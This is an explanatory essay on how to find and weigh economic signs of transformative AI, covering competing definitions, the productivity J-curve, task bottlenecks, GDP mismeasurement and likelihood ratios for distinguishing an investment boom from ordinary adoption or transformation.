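# Early signs of transformative AI in the economy: how to find them, test them and weigh them

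## What transformative AI means and which signs could show it coming

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, probably in much less time. Because the definition depends on economic effect, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, and one that outscored people on every test would not qualify if nobody used it. Researchers disagree about whether the change is coming and how quickly, and the heavy spending on AI in the mid-2020s has added a dispute about whether it has already begun. Anyone trying to settle that dispute needs indicators, which are observable things, such as a survey result or a wage series, whose values make one account of AI's economic future more or less likely than another.

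### Competing definitions

Much of the current usage goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a blog post for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It defined transformative AI roughly as AI that causes a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left too much to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of several ways. It could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a transition. It could be able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition. Karnofsky conceded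 that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Readers tended to take "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed this partly on business talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct it, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original Industrial Revolution is far larger on those charts than the changes from the Black Death, the world wars or later waves of industrial technology. By this standard, a very good decade for productivity would not count as transformative.

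Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three levels. Every level requires change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

- *Narrowly transformative AI* changes one domain for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
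- *Transformative AI*, in their sense, reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity did. A key indicator is a pervasive rise in economic productivity.
- *Radically transformative AI* also shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Their middle level is close to what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that people use widely and improve continually, and that leads to many further innovations. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. The word "transformative" can mislead here, because AI that only matched electricity's impact would qualify on this scale but fall well short of Karnofsky's definition. Only the radical level matches how this section uses "transformative AI" at the top.

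The Stanford Digital Economy Lab maintains a monthly tracker of economic statistics. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* also compares transformative AI with the Industrial Revolution, but adds that the change must unfold in a vastly shorter time. The lab's key example is an economy in which a shortage of labour no longer limits output, and growth comes from intelligent machines that multiply and improve themselves.

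Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, gives the historical reasoning behind that idea. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and workers were comparatively easy to add, so labour was cheap. Industrialisation made machines easy to add, which left labour as the bottleneck and is why wages rose so much. If AI and robots could substitute for both mental and physical work, an economy could add workers the way it now adds machines. Growth would accelerate, and human labour would no longer be the bottleneck. Korinek notes that other bottlenecks would remain, including land, raw materials and perhaps energy.

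Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, who set out the field's open questions in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define the term as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity growth is, roughly, the output growth that more workers and equipment do not explain. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead defines the term by ability alone, as machines that can, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than humans.

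### Why the choice of definition matters

The same economy can have transformative AI under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a laboratory releases a system that can do every job better and more cheaply than a person, but hospitals, insurers and ministries take fifteen years to rebuild their work around it. On the ability test, transformative AI exists on the day of release, and the signs to watch are test results and prices. On the productivity test, it does not exist yet, and the national accounts might show no change for years. Someone using the Stanford definition would look hardest at the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, because it should rise as machines replace labour in production. Karnofsky's surveillance case might not show up in any of these measures.

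Whether a rise or a fall in an indicator counts as a sign can depend on the definition. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six indicators of runaway growth, including a rising ratio of capital to output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this ratio out of its tracker. The ratio may well rise at first, as machines accumulate before they raise output much, but it should fall once automation is driving growth and each unit of capital produces more and more.

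A definition of transformative AI also needs to separate the size of the change from its speed. According to Korinek, living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, which is only about 1.2 percent a year over some 250 years. A definition that requires only an equally large change would therefore include a slow one, and much of the current disagreement is about pace.

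### Three hypotheses

The *investment boom* hypothesis holds that spending on AI has outpaced its use and will not be recouped. Krugman (2026) defends this hypothesis in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* He expects nervous lenders and public hostility to data centres to force companies to postpone or cancel many planned projects.

Under the *ordinary technology* hypothesis, AI's effects are large but take decades to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), arguing that AI methods, AI applications and the adoption of those applications advance on different timescales.

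The *transformation* hypothesis is that growth itself speeds up sharply, and Korinek is among the economists who take it most seriously.

These people disagree less than their labels suggest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and denies being a sceptic. He also says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Krugman compares the present with the late 1990s, when information technology changed the world but many of the companies that led the boom went bankrupt. So an investment boom can end badly and still leave behind an ordinary, very useful technology. A crash in AI shares would support Krugman's prediction about spending, but it would not refute Narayanan's prediction about use or rule out a later transformation.

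*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the United States to 2030, with very different growth rates. The paths are scenarios, not forecasts, and the paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows about 15 percent a year. At that rate, output would rise twentyfold in a little over twenty years. Labour's share of income falls from 60 percent today to 45 percent in the extreme scenario, and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent.

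The economist Diane Coyle compares these figures with recent history in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). She puts growth in the three scenarios at 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year. The spread of broadband added about one percentage point in the late 1990s and took US growth to around 5 percent, so the middle scenario would roughly repeat that boom. For the extreme scenario, she has to use China's quarter-century rise from poverty as the comparison. Coyle doubts the method more than the arithmetic, because she thinks nearly all such studies examine how much more AI will let people produce and few examine what the extra production is for, although growth depends on meeting people's needs. A model of this kind can show what follows if AI takes over a given share of work, but not whether anyone will want the results.

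### The order in which signs should appear

In July 2026 three economists at the US Federal Reserve published *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a guide to the available statistics (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). It sorts indicators into three groups, which follow the sequence that economists associate with general-purpose technologies: capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and finally productivity and the labour market change measurably.

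In bookkeeping, for example, an AI system first becomes able to reconcile a company's accounts more cheaply than a clerk can. Accounting firms then subscribe to it, and cloud companies build data centres to run it. Later, if the firms reorganise their work around the system, each bookkeeper handles more clients, and the firms may hire fewer trainees.

Each step depends on the one before but does not guarantee the next. A model that can do a task in a test may cost too much to fit into a particular firm's systems, and Krugman in effect predicts that much of the money spent at the middle stage will never pay off at the last. The order also affects how to interpret the absence of a later sign. Measured productivity gains from general-purpose technologies have trailed investment by years, so flat productivity in 2026 is weaker evidence against transformative AI than it would be after a decade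 of heavy use.

Not all signs follow this order. Soto and colleagues note that financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, while output and employment data show limited signs of broad change. Market prices reflect what investors expect, so they can move before other signs appear, and those expectations can be wrong. Taking all three groups together, the Fed economists judged in July that the United States was in a buildout phase and that broad displacement of workers had not begun. The Stanford tracker showed no decisive evidence of transformation at the start of the same month.

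### Terms for reading the evidence

A *leading indicator* moves before the change of interest, and a *lagging indicator* moves after it. A restaurant's bookings for next month are a leading indicator of its business, and its annual accounts are a lagging one. An indicator can lead one change without leading another. Spending on data-centre construction leads computing capacity, because builders finish the shell before anyone installs the servers, but it may not lead productivity, since the servers might sit idle.

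*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff make 20 loaves an hour one year and 21.2 the next, labour productivity has risen 6 percent. RAND, the policy research organisation, divides such growth into three parts that add up: improvements in the quality of labour, more capital for each hour of work (capital deepening), and a residual. The residual is *total factor productivity*, or TFP. In the standard accounting,

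growth in output per hour = *a* × growth in capital per hour + (1 − *a*) × growth in labour quality + TFP growth,

where *a* is the capital share. Say it is 0.4 for the bakery, in line with the 60 percent labour share from which Korinek and colleagues start. If the owner's purchases of ovens and mixers raise capital per hour by 10 percent, they account for 4 points of the 6. A slightly more experienced staff, with labour quality up 1 percent, accounts for 0.6. The remaining 1.4 points are TFP: a better shift pattern, less waste, or anything else the other terms miss, errors of measurement included. The split matters for AI because firms can raise labour productivity simply by buying a great deal of equipment. That would look the same in the headline figure as a real gain in efficiency.

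*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's or industry's work AI can do, or how much of that work people already use AI to do. A translator is highly exposed, and a roofer hardly at all. Soto and colleagues put information, finance, and professional and business services in their high-exposure group, and construction, utilities, transport and hospitality in their low-exposure group. Exposure does not show whether a worker will lose a job or become better at it.

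The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without AI. Someone who takes a pill for a cold and recovers in a week has learned little about the pill, because most colds clear up in a week anyway. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so economists have to estimate it. One way to do this for spending on computers is to extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute any spending above it to AI. The Fed economists warn that such estimates may become less reliable over time, as other developments push spending off its old trend.

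### Turning an impression into an indicator

People can feel for years that "AI is everywhere at work" without being able to check it. To test the claim, they have to choose a source, a date and a threshold, and each choice helps define what the claim means.

A suitable source exists. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks, and the bureau releases results every two weeks. Soto and colleagues average four releases at a time, which smooths out noise, and show the results by firm size. Larger firms generally report more use. That bears on "everywhere", because a high national figure could hide a large group of businesses that AI has not reached. One reasonable version of the claim would therefore be:

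*By the last release of December 2027, the four-release average of the share of US firms reporting AI use in the previous two weeks is at least 50 percent in every size class.*

The 50 percent threshold is a judgement about what "most firms" means, and someone with a stricter idea of "everywhere" could choose 80. The number should be fixed before anyone sees the data, along with a rule for what happens if the Census Bureau rewords its question. The claim can now be proved wrong, for instance if firms with hundreds of employees reach the threshold and those with four do not.

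The claim is still only about how many firms use AI. A firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has handed its whole claims department to AI, and Soto and colleagues cite surveys in which many firms report using AI but their use remains shallow. A claim that AI now does much of the work would need a second indicator, such as the share of working hours that employees spend using it, with its own date and threshold.

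## Why large effects can arrive late, unevenly and unnoticed

Even if AI will transform the economy, firms may use it for years before official statistics show much. They may have to reorganise before they see large gains. Tasks that AI cannot do may hold up those it can, statisticians may miss part of the benefit, and people may judge the whole economy by the part they know. There is some evidence for each explanation, but people could also use any of them to defend a technology that never has large effects.

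### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," an observation now called the Solow paradox. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that general-purpose technologies regularly produce such paradoxes. To benefit much from one, a firm has to retrain staff, redesign its processes and write new software. That work creates lasting value, but accountants mostly book it as a running cost. Measured productivity therefore dips below its true level at first and rises above it later, tracing a J-shaped curve.

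Suppose an insurer has 100 staff, each of whom settles ten claims a week. It takes ten of them off claims for a year to rebuild the process around AI. The other 90 settle 900 claims a week, so output per employee falls from ten to nine. Statisticians would have counted an office building as output if the ten had spent the year putting one up, but they do not count a better way of handling claims. Chad Syverson makes the comparison with a building in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation. The next year all 100 staff work on claims and settle twelve each a week. Measured productivity rises by a third in that year, but it is only a fifth higher than before the rebuilding began. Even the fifth overstates the gain in TFP, because part of it is the return on the rebuilding work, which the accounts do not list as capital.

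For the whole economy, the error comes down to a difference between two growth rates:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = *s* × (growth of the capital stock − growth of new investment),

where *s* is the hidden investment as a share of output. Say *s* is 3 percent, new investment is growing 30 percent a year and the stock it adds to is growing 10 percent. Official figures then understate TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 2 percent while the stock still grows at 10, they overstate it by about 0.2. Once both grow at the same rate the error disappears, however large the hidden investment is. For this reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no J-curve for research and development, on which firms have spent heavily but steadily for decades. They found a deep one for software.

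In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) used share prices to estimate the value of assets that accountants do not record. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect trained staff and better processes. An earlier study had estimated, with a wide margin of error, that each dollar of computer capital goes with about $12 of market value, and they used a slightly lower figure. In the final version of the paper, they estimated that US TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017, after adjusting for computer hardware and software.

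The early dip in measured productivity can also reflect a real loss. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants' total factor productivity was at first 1.33 percent lower for each standard deviation increase on an index of AI use. Among firms on the margin of adopting AI, the estimated loss was about 44 percent. Older plants lost the most, and roughly half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked. Inventories of half-finished goods also rose, which suggests that production was disrupted as well as mismeasured. Early adopters that survived grew faster afterwards, as the theory predicts, but leaving out the firms that failed makes the recovery look better than it was. The data end in 2022, before most firms had tried a chatbot, and do not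 show when the gains overtook the losses.

The effects of AI arrive late partly because firms do not know what to reorganise. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which those told how other firms had rebuilt their production around AI found 44 percent more uses for it than the others. If young, growing companies overlook that many uses, old hospitals and ministries probably overlook more.

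### Electricity and computers

Electrification is the standard example of a long lag. Inventors had a working light bulb in 1879. In 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories, according to figures that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David.

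Many early adopters added electric motors to the plant they had. In this "group drive" system, one motor turned a shaft that ran a group of machines, and the factory kept much the same layout it had under steam. Replacing a steam-powered factory that still worked was not profitable. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that factory electrification gathered pace only after 1914–17, when the real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially. In the 1920s firms built new plants with "unit drive", a separate motor for each machine. Without heavy overhead shafts, they could use lighter, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others.

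Electricity's share of power in US manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year over that decade, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before it. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Capital per unit of output, which had been rising in most industries, fell in nearly all of them.

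David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to two largely separate developments, electrification and a change in the labour market. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States, but the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, and employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. The forty years between the light bulb and the 1920s surge are therefore a poor measure of how long reorganisation takes by itself.

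Computers took somewhat less time. Solow made his remark about two decades into the computer era, and the productivity boom came in 1995–2004, when US output per hour grew nearly 3 percent a year. In the 2010s it grew at about half that rate. Some economists doubt that computers and electricity have much in common, and David answers them in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* with further evidence for the parallel. Even if he is right, two cases give little basis for predicting a lag for AI. Firms can buy AI over their existing internet connections, which removes one cause of delay, but they still have to reorganise.

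A long wait also does not guarantee a large or lasting gain. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare the light bulb with the dynamo. The bulb made workplaces safer and more productive, but once every workplace had one, it stopped adding directly to growth. The dynamo added to growth for longer because it kept improving and led to further inventions, such as the redesigned factory. They think generative AI resembles the dynamo and may also speed up research, as the microscope did. They still expect firms to take a long time to integrate it.

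### Bottlenecks

Reorganising does not help much if an essential part of the work stays slow. Suppose AI makes 30 percent of a job's time ten times faster. The job used to take 100 minutes and now takes 73: the untouched 70, plus 3 for the part that took 30. Total time falls 27 percent, and output per hour rises 37 percent. If AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 70 minutes, and output per hour would rise only 43 percent. In general, output per hour is multiplied by

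1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*),

where *p* is the share of time that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster it makes that share. The results, as multiples of the original output per hour, are:

| Share of time AI speeds up | AI ten times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

In the right-hand column, going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by as much as the first 90 percent did. The largest gains come at the end, and until then even a spectacular tool has a modest effect on the whole job. (The sums assume that workers fill the time they save with more of the same work, and that somebody wants the result.)

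Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the US economy. In their model every task is a "weak link", meaning that more of one task cannot easily make up for too little of another. Even infinite output of some tasks therefore leaves total output finite. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the model projects that annual growth will reach only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary, and one input is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to measure how many tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call heroic.

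Gradual improvement in AI can suddenly change how people work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. AI can do one step and a person can check it, or AI can do several in a row, a "chain", and a person can check only the final result. The check takes about as long either way, so each step added to the chain saves human time, provided the AI is reliable enough to complete the whole chain.

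Suppose a job has three steps, each of which takes a person 20 minutes. Checking the AI's work takes 15 minutes, whether it has done one step or all three, and if it has failed, it redoes all the work it was given and the person checks again. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of success on each step, the firm is better off doing the whole job by hand, which takes an hour. That is still true at 60 percent, so doubling the AI's reliability doesn't change the firm's choice. At 70 percent, handing over all three steps takes 44 minutes of human time on average, and the firm switches, although any one step alone would still be quicker by hand, since checking it would take about 21 minutes on average. At 90 percent, the whole job takes an average of 21 minutes of human time. An economist who tracked only the firm's productivity would see no change and then a steep rise, and might look for a breakthrough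 in the AI that never happened.

Demirer and colleagues checked the idea against records of which work tasks people give to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They found that tasks done by AI tend to be next to each other in a workflow. A similar step is more likely to be done by AI when the neighbouring steps are too, and people give AI fewer of the steps it is suited to when those steps are scattered. This supports the part of the theory about chains, but does not yet show the sudden rise in productivity that the theory predicts. The researchers also had to rely on a language model for the order of tasks in many occupations.

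When a firm can drop the last human check on a task, it no longer needs any labour for that task. Infante's *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* gives the example of a firm that translates books. A human translator costs $18,000 a book. Reviewing a machine translation costs at least $6,000, plus the cost of fixing the errors, and every wrong sentence that reaches print costs the firm $50 in lost business. When the machine gets half of the sentences right, using it with a human reviewer saves about 20 percent. Savings grow steadily until accuracy reaches the high nineties, when it becomes cheaper to print the machine's version unread and the firm stops needing translators. Infante acknowledges that the $50 is arbitrary and that real books mix easy and hard passages, which would make the change more gradual. It would be more gradual still across a whole economy, unless many trades stopped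 needing their last human check at about the same time.

One candidate for a bottleneck that many trades share is coordination. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguish an AI's competence at tasks from its ability to work with others. More competence raises what each member of a firm produces. Better coordination raises the size at which the firm works best. In their example, that size is

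1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* measures the average coordination of the firm's members. At 0.75, the level of most people in the example, the best firm has six members. At 0.9 it has about 16, and at 0.99 it has 174. At 1 there is no best size, and a firm with enough customers gains from every further AI it adds. Past that point, one giant AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market.

Jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly in this model. If AI gets better at tasks inside firms that mix people and machines, those firms gradually shed their human specialists. If it gets better at coordinating, people in all-human firms keep their jobs until AI-only firms can undercut their employers. In the worked example, this happens when AI's coordination ability reaches about 0.85, well short of 1. Specialist employment then drops from twelve to zero at once, with no earlier decline to serve as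 a warning.

Imas and colleagues use the distinction to explain why AI that matches people on many tasks has changed the economy so little. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. The explanation seems plausible, but they proposed it after the small effect had been observed. It would deserve more weight if coordination improved and the predicted changes in firms followed. Imas and colleagues say their scenarios are not forecasts, and nobody yet knows how to place a real AI system on their coordination scale.

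### Benefits that GDP misses or misplaces

GDP counts final goods and services at their market prices, so a free service adds almost nothing to it. Someone who gets help with a tax return from a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $200 is better off, but GDP is $200 lower, at least until they spend the money on something else. Economists call the difference between what a service is worth to people and what they pay for it *consumer surplus*. One way to estimate it is to offer people money to give up the service for a while and see how much they want.

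If 100 million Americans each got $50 a month more in value from AI than they paid for it, the surplus would be $60 billion a year, or only 0.2 percent of a $30 trillion economy. The surplus would have to be dozens of times larger to hide a transformation.

Economic statistics can also miss improvements in quality. If a clinic uses AI to catch more illnesses at the same price per visit, statisticians who count visits see no change. Statisticians also value software that a company writes for its own use largely by what the programmers cost. If the same programmers write three times as much with AI, recorded investment may not change.

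AI that firms buy to make something else is an *intermediate input*, and statisticians tend to credit its gains to the wrong industry. Suppose an AI developer doubles the quality of its model without changing the fee, and statisticians miss the improvement. They then understate both the developer's output and the inputs of its customers, such as law firms, so the law firms look more productive than they are. Within one country the two errors roughly cancel, so the national total is about right but the industry figures are wrong. This can mislead anyone who compares industries to find AI's effect.

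Economists disagree about how much all this could hide. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics (Khanna 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*). Some economists made a similar argument when productivity growth slowed after 2004, suggesting that free digital services and poor price indices were concealing the gains. Syverson tested the idea in 2017 and concluded that such errors were real but probably too small to explain the slowdown. Growth of 15 percent a year, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, would be much harder to miss, since people would presumably spend much of the new income on things with a price.

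### Who notices

People who disagree about AI's progress are often accurately describing different experiences. Infante distinguishes a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can sometimes do, from its floor, the easiest thing it sometimes gets wrong. The two are fairly close in people, so a colleague who can prove theorems can usually count the chairs in a room, but they have been far apart in AI models. People who have seen the ceiling therefore expect upheaval, while those who have seen the floor think AI is hype.

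The effects people notice also depend on their jobs. In early field tests collected by Baily and colleagues, programmers finished tasks 56 percent faster with an AI assistant, and call-centre staff became 14 percent more productive. But in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, over 80 percent of firms that used generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. A programmer and a finance director at the same company could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts. Demirer and colleagues' results imply that two people's experiences could also differ when AI can do the same amount of work in both their jobs. AI may take over a whole afternoon's work if the steps it can do follow one another, but save only a few minutes here and there if they are scattered through the day.

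Experts also disagree by profession. AI researchers and executives tend to expect a large effect on growth within decades or even years, while many economists expect a small one. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to bottlenecks, which economists treat as a serious constraint. A researcher who watches models improve every month sees *k* rising in the formula above, while an economist is more likely to ask about *p*.

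Personal impressions are useful for finding out where AI is changing work, but they are a poor guide to how much the economy has changed. History gives some reason to distrust both excited and unimpressed observers. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, wages stagnated for about half a century while factories and machines multiplied, a period economic historians call Engels' Pause. A worker who judged the new machines by their own pay would have missed the largest economic change in centuries. Someone who counted electric lamps in ordinary streets in 1900 would have concluded that two decades of electricity had changed very little. Solow's contemporaries had the opposite experience, because they saw computers all around them but no effect in the productivity figures.

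### When delay becomes an excuse

The obvious objection is that "the gains are delayed" can explain away any absence of evidence. Syverson writes that even persistently slow productivity growth alongside broad adoption would not show that AI is having no effect, because other technologies' J-curves have pushed the official figures down for well over a decade. His logic is right, but a defender of any disappointing technology could make the same argument. In the early years, a J-curve and a failed technology both show heavy spending and few measured gains, so productivity figures alone cannot distinguish them. The theory also makes other predictions, some of which could prove wrong.

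US growth averaged 2.17 percent a year in 2010–17, down from 2.72 percent in 2000–07. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that hidden investment of about $107 billion a year would account for the difference. Companies' recorded investment in AI was then $26–39 billion, so hidden investment would have had to be roughly three or four times as large. The researchers thought that was possible for 2017. AI spending in earlier years was much too small to have caused most of the slowdown.

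In the 2018 draft of the same paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hidden investment did not explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. When they corrected TFP for trillions of dollars of uncounted investment in research, software and hardware, the slowdown became slightly worse, because the correction raised growth even more in the years before 2004.

They also suggest a test of whether a technology is general-purpose. It does not qualify, at least for now, if spending on it does not go with valuable hidden assets. The test infers the value of those assets from share prices, so it works only if investors price firms correctly. In an investment boom, inflated share prices would look exactly like valuable hidden assets. Anyone who uses the test on AI firms in the mid-2020s would need a second measure, such as hours spent on retraining and redesign.

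The J-curve can explain weak productivity figures only for a limited time. Official figures understate growth only while hidden investment is growing faster than the stock it adds to. Once firms' spending on reorganisation levels off, the error should shrink and then reverse. If productivity still stays flat for several years, the J-curve has failed as an explanation. Well before that, firms that reorganised early should be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Investment in AI is associated with faster productivity growth in recent years but was not over the previous decade, and the gains come through firm-specific knowledge that AI helps to build. This is probably the best evidence so far that some firms are reaching the rising part of the J-curve, although well-run firms may simply invest more in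 AI.

Anyone who blames a lack of results on a bottleneck, such as human checking, should also name that bottleneck in advance. AI may then become reliable enough for firms to drop the check, yet output may still not rise. If the person then blames a new bottleneck, their explanation should lose some credibility.

Long delays support some of the three hypotheses more than others. Electricity's forty-year delay fits the ordinary technology hypothesis well. Someone who expects growth to speed up sharply within ten years cannot appeal to the same delay unless they can explain why the reorganisation around AI will happen several times faster. They should therefore expect early adopters to pull ahead soon, and each year in which that does not happen should count more heavily against their view than against Narayanan's.

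## Choosing signs that separate transformation from a boom

How much an observation should count for or against a hypothesis depends on how probable it was under the alternatives. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of a sign if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. When the ratio is 1, the sign carries no information about which of the two is right, however striking it looks. Otherwise it changes the odds:

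odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an analyst gives transformation a 20 percent chance and ordinary technology 80 percent. She learns that spending on data centres has risen by another fifth, which she thinks was 95 percent likely under transformation and 85 percent likely under ordinary technology. The ratio of the two likelihoods is about 1.1, so her forecast of transformation rises only from 20 percent to 22. If she learns instead that early adopters of AI have pulled well ahead of similar firms, and thinks this was 60 percent likely under transformation and only 10 percent likely under ordinary technology, the ratio is 6. That multiplies her starting odds of one to four by six, which raises her forecast to 60 percent.

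The lower of those two probabilities has to cover every other way the sign could come about. For example, well-managed firms tend to try new tools early and to grow faster anyway. If that makes the lead 30 percent likely under ordinary technology, the ratio falls to 2 and her forecast rises only to 33 percent. She should write these probabilities down before she looks at the data, because afterwards it is easy to believe that one's favoured hypothesis predicted whatever happened.

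### Signs that every side expects

Some of the people who disagree most about AI have looked, with little success, for signs that they would predict differently. In July 2025 Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, attended a workshop with a member of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out what the two camps agree on. Both thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. So a record test score and a botched booking, though people regularly cite each as proof, both have likelihood ratios close to 1 in this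 dispute.

The camps did differ on one near-term event, the arrival of AI able to do virtually everything people can do. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that this would probably not happen before 2029. It would settle much of the argument, but too late to serve as a warning. The joint essay ends by calling for measures that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

Like test scores, spending cannot separate a transformation from an investment boom. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* proposes a bet about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The people who expect AGI soon score a point if the data-centre revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia and the capital spending of the big AI companies have doubled year on year by the fourth quarter of 2026. The bet can be settled because it has a date and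 a number, but an investment boom would also produce a doubling.

A reliable sign can still fail to separate transformation from a boom. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) rates capital investment as a highly robust signal and forecasts of economic impact as a weak one. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND review, and human researchers directed and checked it.) The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts. Even an accurate measure of investors' confidence can't distinguish the three hypotheses, because all three predict confidence during a boom.

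Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) recommends watching six things: investment, how long data centres take to build, adoption, AI prices, competition between companies, and public trust. These mostly help to judge whether the spending will pay off, which is a separate question from whether growth will speed up. The same sign can be bad for one and good for the other. Brookings treats strong competition as a threat, because it holds down prices and makes revenue targets harder to reach. But low prices also give hospitals and law firms a reason to use more AI, so a price war could ruin the companies that built the data centres while spreading AI faster through the rest of the economy.

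### What each hypothesis predicts

One way to avoid signs that everyone expects is to describe the competing futures first and then look for where they differ. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* does this for a slow and a fast path to AGI, and the table below does it for the three hypotheses. The comparison works only if "investment boom" means a boom with no acceleration in growth behind it. The predictions are rough, and several are inferences from each side's arguments.

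| Sign | Investment boom | Ordinary technology | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending | Rises, then falls sharply | Rises, perhaps with a slump | Rises, perhaps with a slump |
| Scores on AI tests | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| AI revenue compared with the cost of data centres | Stays far too low | Catches up slowly | Catches up fast, unless competition cuts prices |
| Early adopters compared with similar firms | No lasting lead | A lead opens over many years | A wide lead opens within a few years, in most industries |
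| Speed of AI research as AI does more of it | Slows when funding dries up | Rises moderately, then meets other limits | Rises sharply once AI does nearly all of it |
| Long-term real interest rates | Rise with borrowing, then fall back | Little lasting change | Rise and stay high |
| Capital share of income | No lasting change | Drifts | Climbs towards 100 percent |

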